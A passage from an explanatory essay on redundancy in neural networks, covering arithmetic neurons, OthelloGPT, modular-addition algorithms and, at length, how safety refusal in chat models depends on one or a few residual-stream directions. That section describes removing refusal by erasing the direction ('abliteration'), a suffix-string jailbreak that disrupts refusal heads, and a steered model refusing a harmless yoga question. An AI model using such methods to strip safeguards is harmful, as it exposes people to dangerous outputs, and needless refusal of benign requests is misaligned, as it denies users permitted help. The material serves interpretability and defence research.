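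These overlapping rules produce no self-repair. In every row, the logit of 158 falls by exactly what the missing rules had contributed, as it would with duplicate heads that contribute independently. Overlap between heuristics therefore isn't enough to explain the Hydra effect or the backup heads. Nikankin and colleagues measured accuracy after their ablations, which can't show whether any neuron changed its contribution.

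Other evidence suggests that different groups of neurons produce different digits of the answer. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons that distinguish between problems by their units, tens or hundreds digits. In Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, they found largely distinct groups for the three positions. They then ran the model on one sum while replacing one group's activity with its activity from a second sum. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. When they transferred only the units group's activity from the second sum to the first, the model answered 573.

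In Llama 3 8B, transferring a group of neurons produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The figures for Llama 3 70B were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. When the transfer failed, neurons outside the group may have continued to support the original digit, which would be a form of overlap. The search may also have missed neurons that belong in the group. These tests used sums without carrying, in which each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits in the same position, so separate groups for each digit were as easy as possible to find.

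One direct way to test whether a group's neurons overlap in function is to remove every combination of them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes such a test outside arithmetic, on six neurons linked to the word "an" before a vowel. The researchers ablated almost all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, then tried all 64 subsets of the six. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. Removing any one neuron left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six, so even when the neuron that did most by itself was removed, the other five could make up for its loss.

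These six neurons clearly overlap on the same prompts. Redundancy varied between groups, so we can't infer from this result how much the arithmetic neurons overlap. Researchers could measure this by applying the same method to the neurons that respond to a single sum.

### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on lists of moves to predict which moves are legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that the model is right over 99% of the time, although it was never given the rules or shown a board.

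The forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that the model works out the board state with many independent rules, each limited to a small area. One piece of evidence is that layers repeatedly strengthen and weaken the residual stream's representation of the board during a single run. This is easier to explain if many rules make separate adjustments than if the model calculates each square once. The researchers couldn't rule out that OthelloGPT had also learned a single compact algorithm, but they thought a collection of rules was more likely. A later post, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, defines these rules more exactly. Each concerns a certain number of one player's discs lying in a certain direction before a square with the other player's disc.

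The main reply is that the model represents the whole board coherently. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found directions in its residual stream that indicate whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. They could control the model's behaviour by adding vectors along these directions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all seven learn the layout of the board and represent it in similar ways.

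This reply doesn't refute the claim about heuristics, because local rules could produce the board representation. According to earlier research on OthelloGPT, the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. It uses this intermediate representation in every game, as a unified algorithm requires. The dispute is over whether the model updates the board with one procedure or many.

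The distinction between many local rules and one general rule may be less sharp for a transformer than it seems. A person can apply one rule to each square in turn, but an MLP has no loop that moves across the board, so it may need separate neurons for each square. One commenter on the post about heuristics suggests that a collection of rules may be close to the best method such a network can use. The many local rules could then be a single general rule, repeated for each part of the board.

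The rules of Othello determine where such heuristics can overlap. In any one direction, a move can trap only one length of line, so heuristics for one, two and three trapped discs cover separate cases. But a move can trap lines in several directions at once, and one line is enough to make it legal. If the model checks each direction separately, losing the heuristic for one direction should do little harm when the move also traps discs in another, but should cause errors when no other direction makes the move legal.

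## Could a single unified algorithm be this redundant?

A single algorithm can be highly redundant if a system runs several copies of it. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build reliable computing machines this way, even when each part sometimes fails at random, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956). His basic method was to feed the same input into several identical machines and accept the majority answer.

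With three machines, the vote is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. If each machine is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the probability of a wrong vote is

3η² − 2η³

The part that counts the votes can fail too. Von Neumann showed that repeated voting controls errors only if this part fails less than one time in six. Above that rate, a long computation is no more reliable than a coin toss. The protection also requires many extra parts. His first complete construction roughly tripled the number of parts for each step added to the longest chain of computation.

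Disabling one of the three machines usually wouldn't change the final answer. But all three run the same procedure on every input, so the system contains no collection of heuristics. A model that still works after losing a part therefore doesn't necessarily rely on many different rules.

### Three votes

Suppose a model has three routes to an answer, each right on 90% of problems, and gives the majority answer. If the routes err independently, all three are right on 72.9% of problems and exactly two are right on 24.3%, so the majority is right on 97.2%. Three identical copies make the same errors, so their majority is right on only 90%.

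Von Neumann's machines were also identical, but their errors came from random breakdowns, not from the procedure they ran. A trained language model has no such breakdowns in ordinary use and computes essentially the same logits for the same input. Exact copies would help it only if it were damaged, while routes with different errors would improve its answers even when it was intact.

Ablation also distinguishes the two arrangements. If we remove one of the three independent routes and settle ties at random, accuracy falls from 97.2% to 90%, because each route was correcting some of the others' errors. Removing one of the identical copies leaves accuracy unchanged, so in this example an unchanged accuracy after ablation is a sign of copies.

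Real routes probably fall between these extremes. If all three routes fail together on 5% of problems and make their other errors independently, the majority answer is right on about 94% of problems.

### Degeneracy in biology

Biologists make a similar distinction between redundancy and degeneracy. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* uses "redundancy" only for structurally identical components that serve the same function. According to *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology*, the biologists Edelman and Gally defined degeneracy in 2001 as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output.

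The genetic code is a standard example of redundancy in biology, because several different codons (groups of three DNA letters) stand for the same amino acid. Another is the production of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Cells can make it through glycolysis or oxidative phosphorylation, which differ in efficiency and by-products.

The cell translates all codons by one procedure, so different structures can take part in a single algorithm. The two ways of making ATP, however, are different chemical processes that yield the same product, more like separate heuristics that support the same answer. Two attention heads with different weights but similar effects could therefore be parts of a single algorithm or separate heuristics.

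Degeneracy can also exist between systems instead of within one. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes work by the neuroscientist Eve Marder on two simulated networks of neurons that produced the same firing pattern with completely different ion channel and synapse properties. Recordings from real animals showed the same thing. A working network can therefore be built in several ways, but this doesn't mean that any one network contains a backup.

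### One procedure on several circles

Small networks trained on modular addition are a detailed example of one algorithm running in several versions. In addition modulo 7, we divide the sum by 7 and keep the remainder, so 3 + 6 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo the prime 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered almost all the others correctly.

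The network represents numbers as positions on circles, as GPT-J does. On each circle, the number a has the angle w × a, where w is a whole number k times 360°/113. This k is the circle's frequency. The network carries out three steps on each circle:

1. Find the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. Combine them into the sine and cosine of w(a + b).
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)).

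A cosine has its highest value, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only if c is the right answer. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their scores:

logit of c ≈ α₁ cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + … + α₅ cos(w₅(a + b − c))

The αs are fixed weights. Nanda and colleagues found that this formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

An invented example with a smaller modulus makes the redundancy easier to see. The table gives the scores for 3 + 6 modulo 7, using three frequencies with equal weights.

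| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | 1 and 2 together | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

One unit is a turn of about 51° at frequency 1, twice that at frequency 2 and three times that at frequency 3. At every frequency, the procedure is to turn by three units, then by six more, and measure how far each possible answer is from the result. Since 7 is prime, each circle has a separate position for every number, so any one frequency is enough to find the right answer.

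Each frequency gives fairly high scores to different wrong answers: 1 and 3 for frequency 1, and 5 and 6 for frequency 2. Adding the frequencies together cancels these high scores, so the right answer's lead grows from 0.38 with one frequency to 1.60 with any two and 3.50 with all three. Removing a frequency reduces the lead, but the remaining ones still produce the right answer by the same method.

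This also explains how training could produce several versions of one procedure even if it doesn't select for resistance to damage. With 113 possible answers and a weight of 1, a single frequency would give the right answer a lead of only about 0.0015 over the closest wrong one. Combining several frequencies can make that lead much larger.

The ablations fit this account. The loss rose significantly when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, and fell by 70% when they removed all the other frequencies. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the sines and cosines for the five frequencies, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

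Removing a frequency from this network takes away exactly what that frequency contributed to each logit, so there is no self-repair, and no other part of the network has to compensate. But a single algorithm can also have backups, as with the name movers in GPT-2 small.

### Clocks and pizzas

The method that Nanda and colleagues found is the original version of the clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later described in GPT-J. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used another method, which they named the pizza. Instead of adding the two angles, these networks take the average of the two points on the circle. That average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends on a + b. The score for each answer becomes

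|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, because their average is then near the centre and its direction is hard to determine. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8, even though their sums differ.

Using several circles reduces this problem. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the first factor is only 0.22 at frequency 1, where 3 and 6 are almost opposite, but it is 0.90 at frequency 2 and 0.62 at frequency 3. Zhong and colleagues tested this in a pizza network by keeping only one circle in its representation of the input numbers. Accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles. A clock network with three circles reached 100%.

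The pizza network behaves like the three voters with different errors, even though all its circles use the same method. Copies of one algorithm can therefore correct one another's errors if their settings, such as their frequencies, differ. Finding that two routes fail on different inputs does not show that they are different heuristics.

The method a network learns depends largely on how freely it can adjust its attention. Networks whose attention weights were fixed to be equal tended to learn the pizza method, while those with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock method. Zhong and colleagues suggest that networks between these extremes may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

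Many networks don't fit either description neatly. By Zhong and colleagues' strict measure, only 34% of their one-layer transformers represented numbers on clean circles, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. The account of the pizza algorithm was also incomplete at first. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had checked what the MLP computes by listing its output for every input, but had not explained how the MLP computes it.

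### Attempts to unify them

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

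A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors in this way. According to McCracken and colleagues, each neuron instead responds to an approximate group of answers that lie close together on its circle. Neurons with different frequencies pick out different groups, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. The researchers tested MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Across a wide range of training settings, they could replace the neurons' activity with simple combinations of waves without reducing accuracy.

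They also proved how many frequencies are enough, assuming that the network adds equally weighted cosine scores and that its frequencies are random. For a modulus n, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ if the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 0.4. A single frequency gives a lead of 0.0015. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n.

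Whether the frequencies can replace one another depends on the modulus. With a modulus of 66, a circle of frequency 11 has only six positions, so it can determine the answer's remainder when divided by 6 but can't distinguish 2 from 8. Other frequencies have to supply the missing information. So the components of the same abstract algorithm can each be enough to find the whole answer, or they may have to be combined to find it.

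An earlier attempt at unification shows why some caution is needed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis by Nanda and colleagues to a wider class of mathematical operations, including the combination of permutations (ways of reordering a list). McCracken and colleagues report that later research on permutations found that networks trained under the same conditions had learned something different. McCracken's group believes its own account covers both cases, but it hasn't tested the many operations in between.

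### Four ways to tell copies from heuristics

The voting example and the modular addition networks suggest four tests of whether redundant routes run the same procedure.

| Test | Result expected from copies | Result expected from different heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer an intermediate quantity from one problem to another | Every route changes its answer as the new value implies | Some routes have no such quantity, or use it differently |
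| Run each route alone and compare its errors | The errors coincide, or differ as the copies' settings predict | The errors depend on which inputs each rule covers |
| Use inputs unlike those in training | Each copy can handle the new inputs if the procedure is general | Each rule fails outside its own range |
| Remove routes in growing numbers | Performance weakens across the task until every input fails | Inputs that depend on the missing rules fail first |

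Researchers have applied the first test to language models most directly. Feucht and colleagues did so by moving sums between problems about months and plain additions, and Lindsey and colleagues by swapping Texas for California. But both experiments show only that some route uses the quantity. To show that several redundant routes are copies, researchers would have to repeat the transfer for each route while disabling the others.

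Evidence about shared errors in language models is less direct. When Nikankin and colleagues removed single arithmetic rules, the damage was selective, but this doesn't show which problems each rule would get wrong by itself. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* would allow a fuller test, because each of its GPT-2 circuits can perform the task alone. If the circuits failed on the same sentences, that would be some evidence that they use the same method.

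Modular addition shows why unfamiliar inputs matter. Nanda and colleagues studied a network that memorised the answers during about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, then gradually learned the general method while retaining the memorised answers. For a time it could answer the training pairs in two very different ways, but only the general method could work on pairs it had never seen.

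Language models are harder to test this way because their training text is so large that researchers can rarely be sure an input is unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues came close to such a test when they repeated both names. Their three-step procedure can't handle that case, but GPT-2 small usually can.

Several studies of language models have removed parts together, including the studies of arithmetic rules and of the six neurons linked to "an". They show that removing a group matters more than removing a single member, but this would be true whether the parts were copies of each other or separate heuristics. To tell which, researchers would need to record which inputs the model gets wrong at each stage of removal. They would first need to find the whole group, which has proved difficult even for the name movers and their backups.

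### When do two descriptions refer to one algorithm?

One could object that these tests assume a network contains a definite number of algorithms, when the number depends on the level of detail at which we describe it. The network that adds modulo 113 has 512 MLP neurons, of which 433 each mostly follow a single frequency. A researcher could describe each neuron as a heuristic that responds to certain sums, group the neurons into five versions of the clock, or describe the whole network as one sum of cosines.

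These descriptions don't conflict, since each leaves out details that the one before it includes. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard method for searching a network of connected points. Programmers can write that method with different data structures, which produces different machine code, but each program still performs the same search.

Contradictions between two descriptions at the same level are a more serious problem. Researchers often test such descriptions with methods based on causal abstraction. They run a proposed algorithm on one input but replace a variable's value with the value it has on another input, then make the corresponding change to the matching activity in the network. If the two outputs agree after every such change, the algorithm and the network are perfectly aligned.

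In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this standard identifies a single algorithm. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

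The researchers tried two candidate algorithms, and both aligned perfectly with the network. They found 159 perfect matches in total, counting the different places where each algorithm could be located. They also found 85 circuits that computed XOR without any errors when they removed the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps.

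When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Keeping only the circuits with the fewest parts still left more than one explanation. If these results apply to language models, finding several valid circuits for a task doesn't show that the model contains several mechanisms, and a perfect match with one algorithm doesn't rule out others.

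The problem may not be equally severe in every network. XOR has only four basic inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When the researchers trained networks to perform more logical operations at once, up to four, the number of explanations fell. A proposed algorithm for addition modulo 113 has to fit thousands of pairs of numbers and the sizes of the logits for all the wrong answers. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't limited to XOR.

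They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

Clock and pizza networks both represent the angle of a + b and compare it with each possible answer, so at that level of description they run the same algorithm. Only a more detailed description predicts that a pizza network will give a weaker score when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle. A claim that redundant routes share an algorithm therefore has to specify which quantities they share and how their errors may differ.

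## Does any behaviour depend on a single point, as refusal seems to?

Most of the behaviours discussed so far survive the loss of any one part of the model, but refusal appears to be an exception. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that in each of 13 open chat models, this behaviour depended on one direction in the residual stream. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

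### One direction for refusal

The residual stream's component along any one direction is a single number. Arditi and colleagues compared the models' internal states on harmful and harmless requests, looking for a direction that separated the two and also controlled refusal.

Erasing whatever the stream contained along this direction made the models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding to the stream along the same direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". The direction was therefore necessary and sufficient for refusal in these tests.

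Erasing it did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because the test covers topics such as conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what the models refuse to discuss.

Calling this direction necessary for refusal is too strong for some of the models. In a second test, with each developer's default instructions in the prompt, three Qwen models complied with 78% to 84% of harmful requests after the change, but three Llama-2 models complied with only 4% to 23%. Something other than this direction could still keep the Llama-2 models from complying. Their default instructions contain explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that the wording of those instructions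 doesn't fully explain the difference.

Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that internal states at the end of the user's request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the formatting tokens that follow cluster by whether the model will refuse. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still represent a request as harmful.

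### Many components, one direction

A behaviour can depend on one direction even if many components write to that direction. Suppose that five heads each add 1 unit along the refusal direction when a request is harmful, and that the model refuses if the total is above 2.5. The model would still refuse with any two heads removed, because the total would be 3, but it would stop refusing if the direction were removed, because the total would be 0.

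| Intervention | Total along the direction | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Yes |
| Remove any one head | 4 | Yes |
| Remove any two heads | 3 | Yes |
| Remove any three heads | 2 | No |
| Erase the direction | 0 | No |

None of the five heads matters much alone, but they all use the same direction, so erasing it disables them together. A backup head could compensate for the loss of some of the five, but not for the loss of the direction, because its own output would disappear too. Self-repair also fails if researchers erase the direction throughout the model, because this removes anything that later components add along it to compensate.

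Bottlenecks like this are common in transformers. In GPT-2 small, the logit of "Mary" depends on the final residual stream's component along one direction. Erasing that direction at the end of the model would remove the direct contributions of the three name movers and all eight backups, even though the heads can partly replace one another.

Some directions associated with refusal may do little more than determine the opening words of an answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied how Qwen3-1.7B declines questions it lacks the knowledge to answer, rather than harmful requests. The ten tokens that most closely matched the direction associated with these replies were all versions of "as", their most common opening. The paper interprets the direction as a late commitment to that opening rather than a general representation of the model's knowledge.

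Many components write to the refusal direction in at least one model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much each attention head in OLMo-3-7B contributed to the refusal decision. The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' total, the top ten accounted for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied about 38% of what the model wrote at the decision position. Erasing the single direction still reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero, and it left the model's moral judgements almost unchanged. The low starting rate makes this a fairly weak test of whether the direction is necessary.

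A large number of contributors doesn't prove that they can replace one another. If the model in the example refused only when the total was above 4.5, removing any one head would stop it from refusing. Two studies come closer to testing for redundancy by asking whether part of the machinery is enough to produce refusal:

- *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) pushed four models towards refusal through selected components. Between 28% and 48% of the available components reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of using them all. In Qwen3-4B and Mistral-3.2-Small, the components left out of the selection could still produce 35% and 18% of the effect, so these two models seem to encode refusal more redundantly.
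- *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods of choosing the 1% of neurons most important for refusal. In four models, only 3% to 6% of the neurons chosen by either method appeared in both sets, but changing either set was enough to make a model refuse.

Both results show that several sets of parts can produce refusal when researchers intervene, but not that the intact model would still refuse if it lost one of those sets.

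Components that can replace one another may also fail together because they read the same input. Arditi and colleagues examined a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) in which a meaningless string follows the request. In Qwen 1.8B, the string shifted attention away from the harmful request in the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction, and their contributions fell sharply. They analysed only one string in one model, but the result shows that eight heads offer little protection if the same input disrupts them all.

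The bottleneck can also help defend a model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found a refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba, a model that carries information along a text without attention. When a detector flagged a request as harmful, the researchers strengthened the model's signal along that direction. This reduced the success rate of one type of automated jailbreak from 22% to 6% on 100 prompts.

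### More than one refusal direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the claim that only one direction controls refusal. They searched for directions that controlled refusal and had little effect on harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A two-dimensional cone contains every weighted sum of two perpendicular directions in which neither weight is negative. The cones they found had up to five dimensions, although more of the directions in the larger cones had only weak effects.

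Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one direction can also weaken a perpendicular one in later layers, because those layers compute new values from everything they receive. Wollschläger's team therefore introduced a stricter test, in which two directions are representationally independent if erasing either one leaves the other as strong as before, relative to the rest of the stream, at every layer.

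Several directions nearly met this standard and still affected refusal more than random directions did. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the ones before it. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several together disabled more refusals than erasing one, which suggests that they contribute in different ways. But every search used the same target answers, which may have made it harder to find fully distinct mechanisms.

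Having several directions doesn't necessarily make refusal more robust. If two directions were backups for each other, erasing one would have little effect, but in these experiments erasing a single direction was often enough to stop a refusal. Suppose a model refuses when two signals add up to more than 3, and each signal has a strength of 2. Removing either one stops the refusal, so this model has two points of failure instead of one. The weaker independent directions may be partly redundant, since erasing any one of them leaves many refusals intact.

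Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied a wider range of refusals, with 11 categories that included harmful requests, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as human. The directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. However, adding almost any of them made three chat models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The style of refusal depended on the direction. One made the model stress that it wasn't human, while another produced short expressions of confusion.

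Erasing directions gave a different picture. The table shows what percentage of the original refusals disappeared on a mixed set of requests.

| Model | Most effective direction from one category | One direction from all categories combined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 87% |

The combined direction is still a single direction, so these results support the idea of a shared bottleneck even though the categories differ. The low figures for single categories are hard to reconcile with another result in the study. Erasing a direction for harmful requests suppressed safety refusals in general, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of incomplete questions and other requests unrelated to safety.

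Joad and colleagues explain the overlap by splitting the stream into features, as circuit tracing does with MLPs. They found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, plus others specific to a topic or style. They also cite a 2026 finding that "hydra" refusal features stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. These seem much like backup heads and would give refusal some redundancy.

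In many chat models, changing the stream along one well-chosen direction seems to be enough to switch most safety refusals on or off. The evidence now contradicts the stronger claim that each model represents refusal along exactly one direction. How well the change works, and what else it affects, depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson found that erasing the refusal direction also reduced the accuracy of moral judgements from 75% to 60%. GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in a small test, changing that reasoning could make it comply instead of refusing, or refuse instead of complying. In a model like that, the text it has already written partly determines whether it refuses.

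### Can training spread refusal out?

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) suggests that refusal is easy to remove because the refusals used in training are short and similar. ("Abliteration" is a common name for erasing a refusal direction.) The researchers fine-tuned models on longer refusals that gave a neutral overview of the topic, declined the request and briefly explained why. Three of these models still scored between 90.9 and 96.7 out of 100 for refusal after their refusal directions were erased, whereas ordinary versions became much less safe.

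In two of the three models, the erasure also lowered a general knowledge score by about 5 points. This fits the idea that refusal had become more mixed up with the models' other abilities. But the scores don't show how the models represented refusal after the new training. Refusal may have been spread across several directions, or it may still have relied on one that the attack failed to identify. The models were also small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

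*INSEP* (2026) proposes a defence that makes the refusal direction harder to separate, and lists the attacks that researchers have used to test earlier defences. A defence that withstands the loss of one direction may still fail against an attack that targets several.

### One or two neurons for a verdict

Other behaviours also depend heavily on a few parts. In the true-or-false task that Ahmad and colleagues studied, one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models had a large effect on the verdict. The table shows how far the right verdict's logit exceeded the wrong one's, summed over a true statement and its false partner. The third column gives this sum after the researchers swapped the neurons' values between the two statements, which reverses the neurons' signal.

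| Model | Intact | Signal reversed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe this share as the part of the total effect that the core neurons carry. That would make the effect highly concentrated, since these models have hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons. But the share measures the loss from reversing the signal. If the advantage changes linearly with the signal's strength, removing the signal would reduce the advantage by about half as much, or 26% to 28%. Even with the signal reversed, the right verdict kept an average advantage, so other parts of the model must also support it.

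The two core neurons in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral may also partly compensate for each other. Small changes to both at once affected later units more than the combined effects of changing each one separately. Ahmad and colleagues suggest this is because, when only one neuron changes, the other still carries part of the signal.

These neurons probably don't determine on their own whether a statement is true. Each computes only a single number, so earlier components must already have retrieved most of the relevant facts. As with refusal, many components may contribute to a result that later parts of the model read from very few places.

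### Super weights

The most extreme dependence found so far is on individual parameters. Yu and co-authors (2024) coined the term "super weights" for single parameters whose removal ruins a language model. They are in the matrices through which MLPs write to the residual stream.

A parameter can be indispensable without being a good one to train when teaching the model something new. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that training only between 100 and 8,192 such weights, with all the others fixed, didn't work. Useful changes to the model evidently require changing other weights too.

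*House of Cards* (2024) describes a related dependence on a small group of "massive weights" in one layer. When the researchers set these to zero, the model only repeated the user's prompt. When they instead set all the other weights in the same matrices to zero, the model could still generate text, though not the same text as before. The number of weights that mattered varied between models.

These weights matter because they produce massive activations, a few values in the residual stream that can be 100,000 times larger than the others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found them in many models. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stay almost the same whatever the input, and they make attention heads concentrate on the tokens where they occur.

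Massive activations work like constants that the rest of the model has learned to rely on. Removing one does widespread damage, but this doesn't mean that the model's knowledge or reasoning passes through it. The damage resembles that from zero-ablating an attention head, which removes the head's constant output as well as its information about the input. Erasing the refusal direction has a much narrower effect, leaving the model fluent and able to answer other questions.

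### Does narrow fine-tuning create bottlenecks?

Refusal may depend on a single point because of how models learn it. Pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of text, so it may learn several partial ways of reaching the same answer. Safety training often uses thousands of similar refusals, and a single mechanism may be enough to produce them all. None of these studies tests this hypothesis by comparing how redundant the same behaviour is when a model learns it in pretraining and when it learns it in safety training.

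The history of OLMo-3 offers some support. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction in the finished model with its closest equivalent before safety training and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155. Two unrelated directions would typically score about 0.012. A stricter comparison, which corrects for the model's activity varying more along some directions than others, gave less than 0.07 in 95% of cases. The earlier model therefore contained a weak precursor, but the refusal direction is largely new. By contrast, the model's representation of moral content had almost settled by the end of pretraining, then rotated once during fine-tuning. That representation occupied only three dimensions, which shows that pretraining can also produce compact representations.

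Evidence also suggests that refusal begins before chat training. Joad and colleagues cite research in which models without this training refused many requests, and refusal directions from chat models also worked in them. Fine-tuning may strengthen a weak tendency in some models and create a mostly new one in others.

Studies of fine-tuning in general give mixed results:

- *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) measured how a model's internal states changed after training on three tasks. At layer 7, one direction accounted for 68% to 79% of the variance in the change. At layer 22, it accounted for only 17% to 33%.
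- *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) looked at the changes in the weights. The strongest direction contained 6.6 times as large a share of the change as it would in random noise, but this was still only 4.2% of the total.
- *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves a strong bias in a model's internal states, which researchers can detect even among the larger changes from general chat training.

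Fine-tuning can thus leave a concentrated trace, but the learned behaviour doesn't necessarily depend on it. In the paper on supervised fine-tuning, the main direction of change was mostly unrelated to the skill the model was learning, so erasing that direction might not remove the skill.

Later units already respond to the true-or-false neurons before instruction tuning, so pretraining can also make a behaviour depend heavily on a few parts. The longer refusals show that fine-tuning doesn't have to produce a behaviour that disappears when one direction is removed. The variety of the training examples may therefore matter more than the training stage. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on uniform refusals and another on the same number of varied ones, then comparing how many directions must be removed before each copy stops refusing.

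## What does it show that many weights and layers can be removed?

Removing a single super weight can ruin a language model, but engineers can often delete half of a model's weights with little measured loss. They call this pruning and use it to make models smaller and cheaper to run. The model may contain many mechanisms that duplicate one another, but the deleted weights could also be noise, or have been useful only during training. They could store knowledge that the test didn't require, or each supply a small share of one function.

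### Removing single weights

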